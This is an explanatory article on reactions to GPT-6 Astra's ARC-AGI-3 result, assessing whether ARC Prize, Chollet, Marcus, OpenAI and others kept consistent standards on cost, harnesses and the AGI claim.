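ARC Prize had also expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. After Astra's run, ARC Prize acknowledged that this was wrong, and it now thinks leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he had forecast, and he moved his predicted date for AGI earlier.

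Chollet had committed himself to this when ARC-AGI-3 came out, saying that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. A user in the forum thread had predicted that he would instead accuse the companies of gaming the test and then release ARC-AGI-4. ARC Prize is exploring ideas for its next benchmarks, but it called Astra's result "a major milestone worth celebrating" and made no accusation of gaming.

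### Who kept to their own standard

ARC Prize published its $10,000 spending limit before OpenAI brought o3-preview to be tested, so ARC Prize didn't invent the limit to exclude o3. It had also written in June 2024 that brute-force search isn't how people reason. But Chollet's definition of intelligence hasn't always penalised expensive search. His 2019 formula doesn't count computation, and ARC Prize added the efficient use of a skill to its definition only in March 2025, three months after the o3 result.

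As prices fell, ARC Prize's main objection to high scores shifted from spending at test time to practice beforehand. In the Fast Company article, "preemptive brute forcing" refers to attempts to guess every possible task in advance. The objection to practice is the older of the two. Chollet argued in 2019 that developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data, and his formula does count practice.

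His objection to special harnesses also predates Astra. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that he argued at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that models did well only when people built elaborate scaffolding around them, and that the scaffolding was the human intelligence. By that standard the provider adapter is a mild case, since it contains nothing about the games. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores and plans to publish both for other models.

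ARC Prize has been less consistent about cost. In 2024 it described o3-preview as not yet economical when the smaller run cost about five times as much as a person. Astra's cheapest run cost five to nine times as much as a person for each completed game, yet ARC Prize's summary emphasised that Astra had surpassed people in action efficiency. It disclosed all the costs in its post, but it also repeated an unfair comparison from 2024. It priced the electricity a player's brain uses at 0.067 cents per game and called this a closer proxy for comparison with AI, although Astra's figure is a retail price, not the cost of electricity.

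Marcus had the least to revise, because price was only one of his objections. In 2024 he wrote that even if o3 became 1,000 times cheaper, it would not be as good as science graduates and probably not as versatile. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost several thousand times lower than that of the larger o3-preview run. That passes both the price and science-graduate marks, so on that benchmark only his point about versatility still stands. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the new model looked impressive and that the key question was how robust its abilities were, which he had also asked about o3. He found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of the games. He had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, so he too had a stake in how people read the result.

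Ord kept the cost objection and now applies it to AI agents on long tasks, which is a consistent standard and not a retreat.

Enthusiasts reported the conditions of a result less consistently than sceptics did. OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% in the second paragraph of its announcement and mentioned the harness only in a footnote, without giving the cost of the run. Its table placed that score beside other models' results from the standard harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage and later acknowledged the mistake.

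In 2024, Simon Willison, the programmer who had compared o3 with a brute-force chess computer, mentioned the thousands of dollars of computing behind its score. In 2026, he gave both of Astra's scores with their harnesses and costs. Some critics discounted the scores too much. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's scores depended on "heavy prompt optimization", but the adapter changes how the model's memory works, and OpenAI says the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

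### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI came close to claiming that it had built AGI when it launched Astra on 3 September 2026, but it did not formally declare it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Fortune (2026), he thought that Astra's ability to operate a computer could mark the start of the AGI era. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes another report in which Brockman, asked whether this was a formal declaration, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" days earlier.

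OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". EconoTimes points out that the Astra announcement gave no result on GDPval, which tests economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The announcement's tables compare Astra only with other models, so they can't show whether it outperforms people at most work. On Artificial Analysis' broad index, Astra scored 61.2, against 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, which is hard to reconcile with its very large jump on ARC-AGI-3. Brockman may turn out to be right, but OpenAI has not tested the claim against its own definition.

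On the same day, ARC Prize wrote that Astra represented meaningful progress towards generalisation, but "we are not claiming that it is AGI". TNW reports that Knoop wrote "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's reason was that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals. It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard.

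In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize's next benchmark might not include such tasks. The organization says it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Most people would do badly on either, so a low score from a machine would not show that it fails at something ordinary people find easy.
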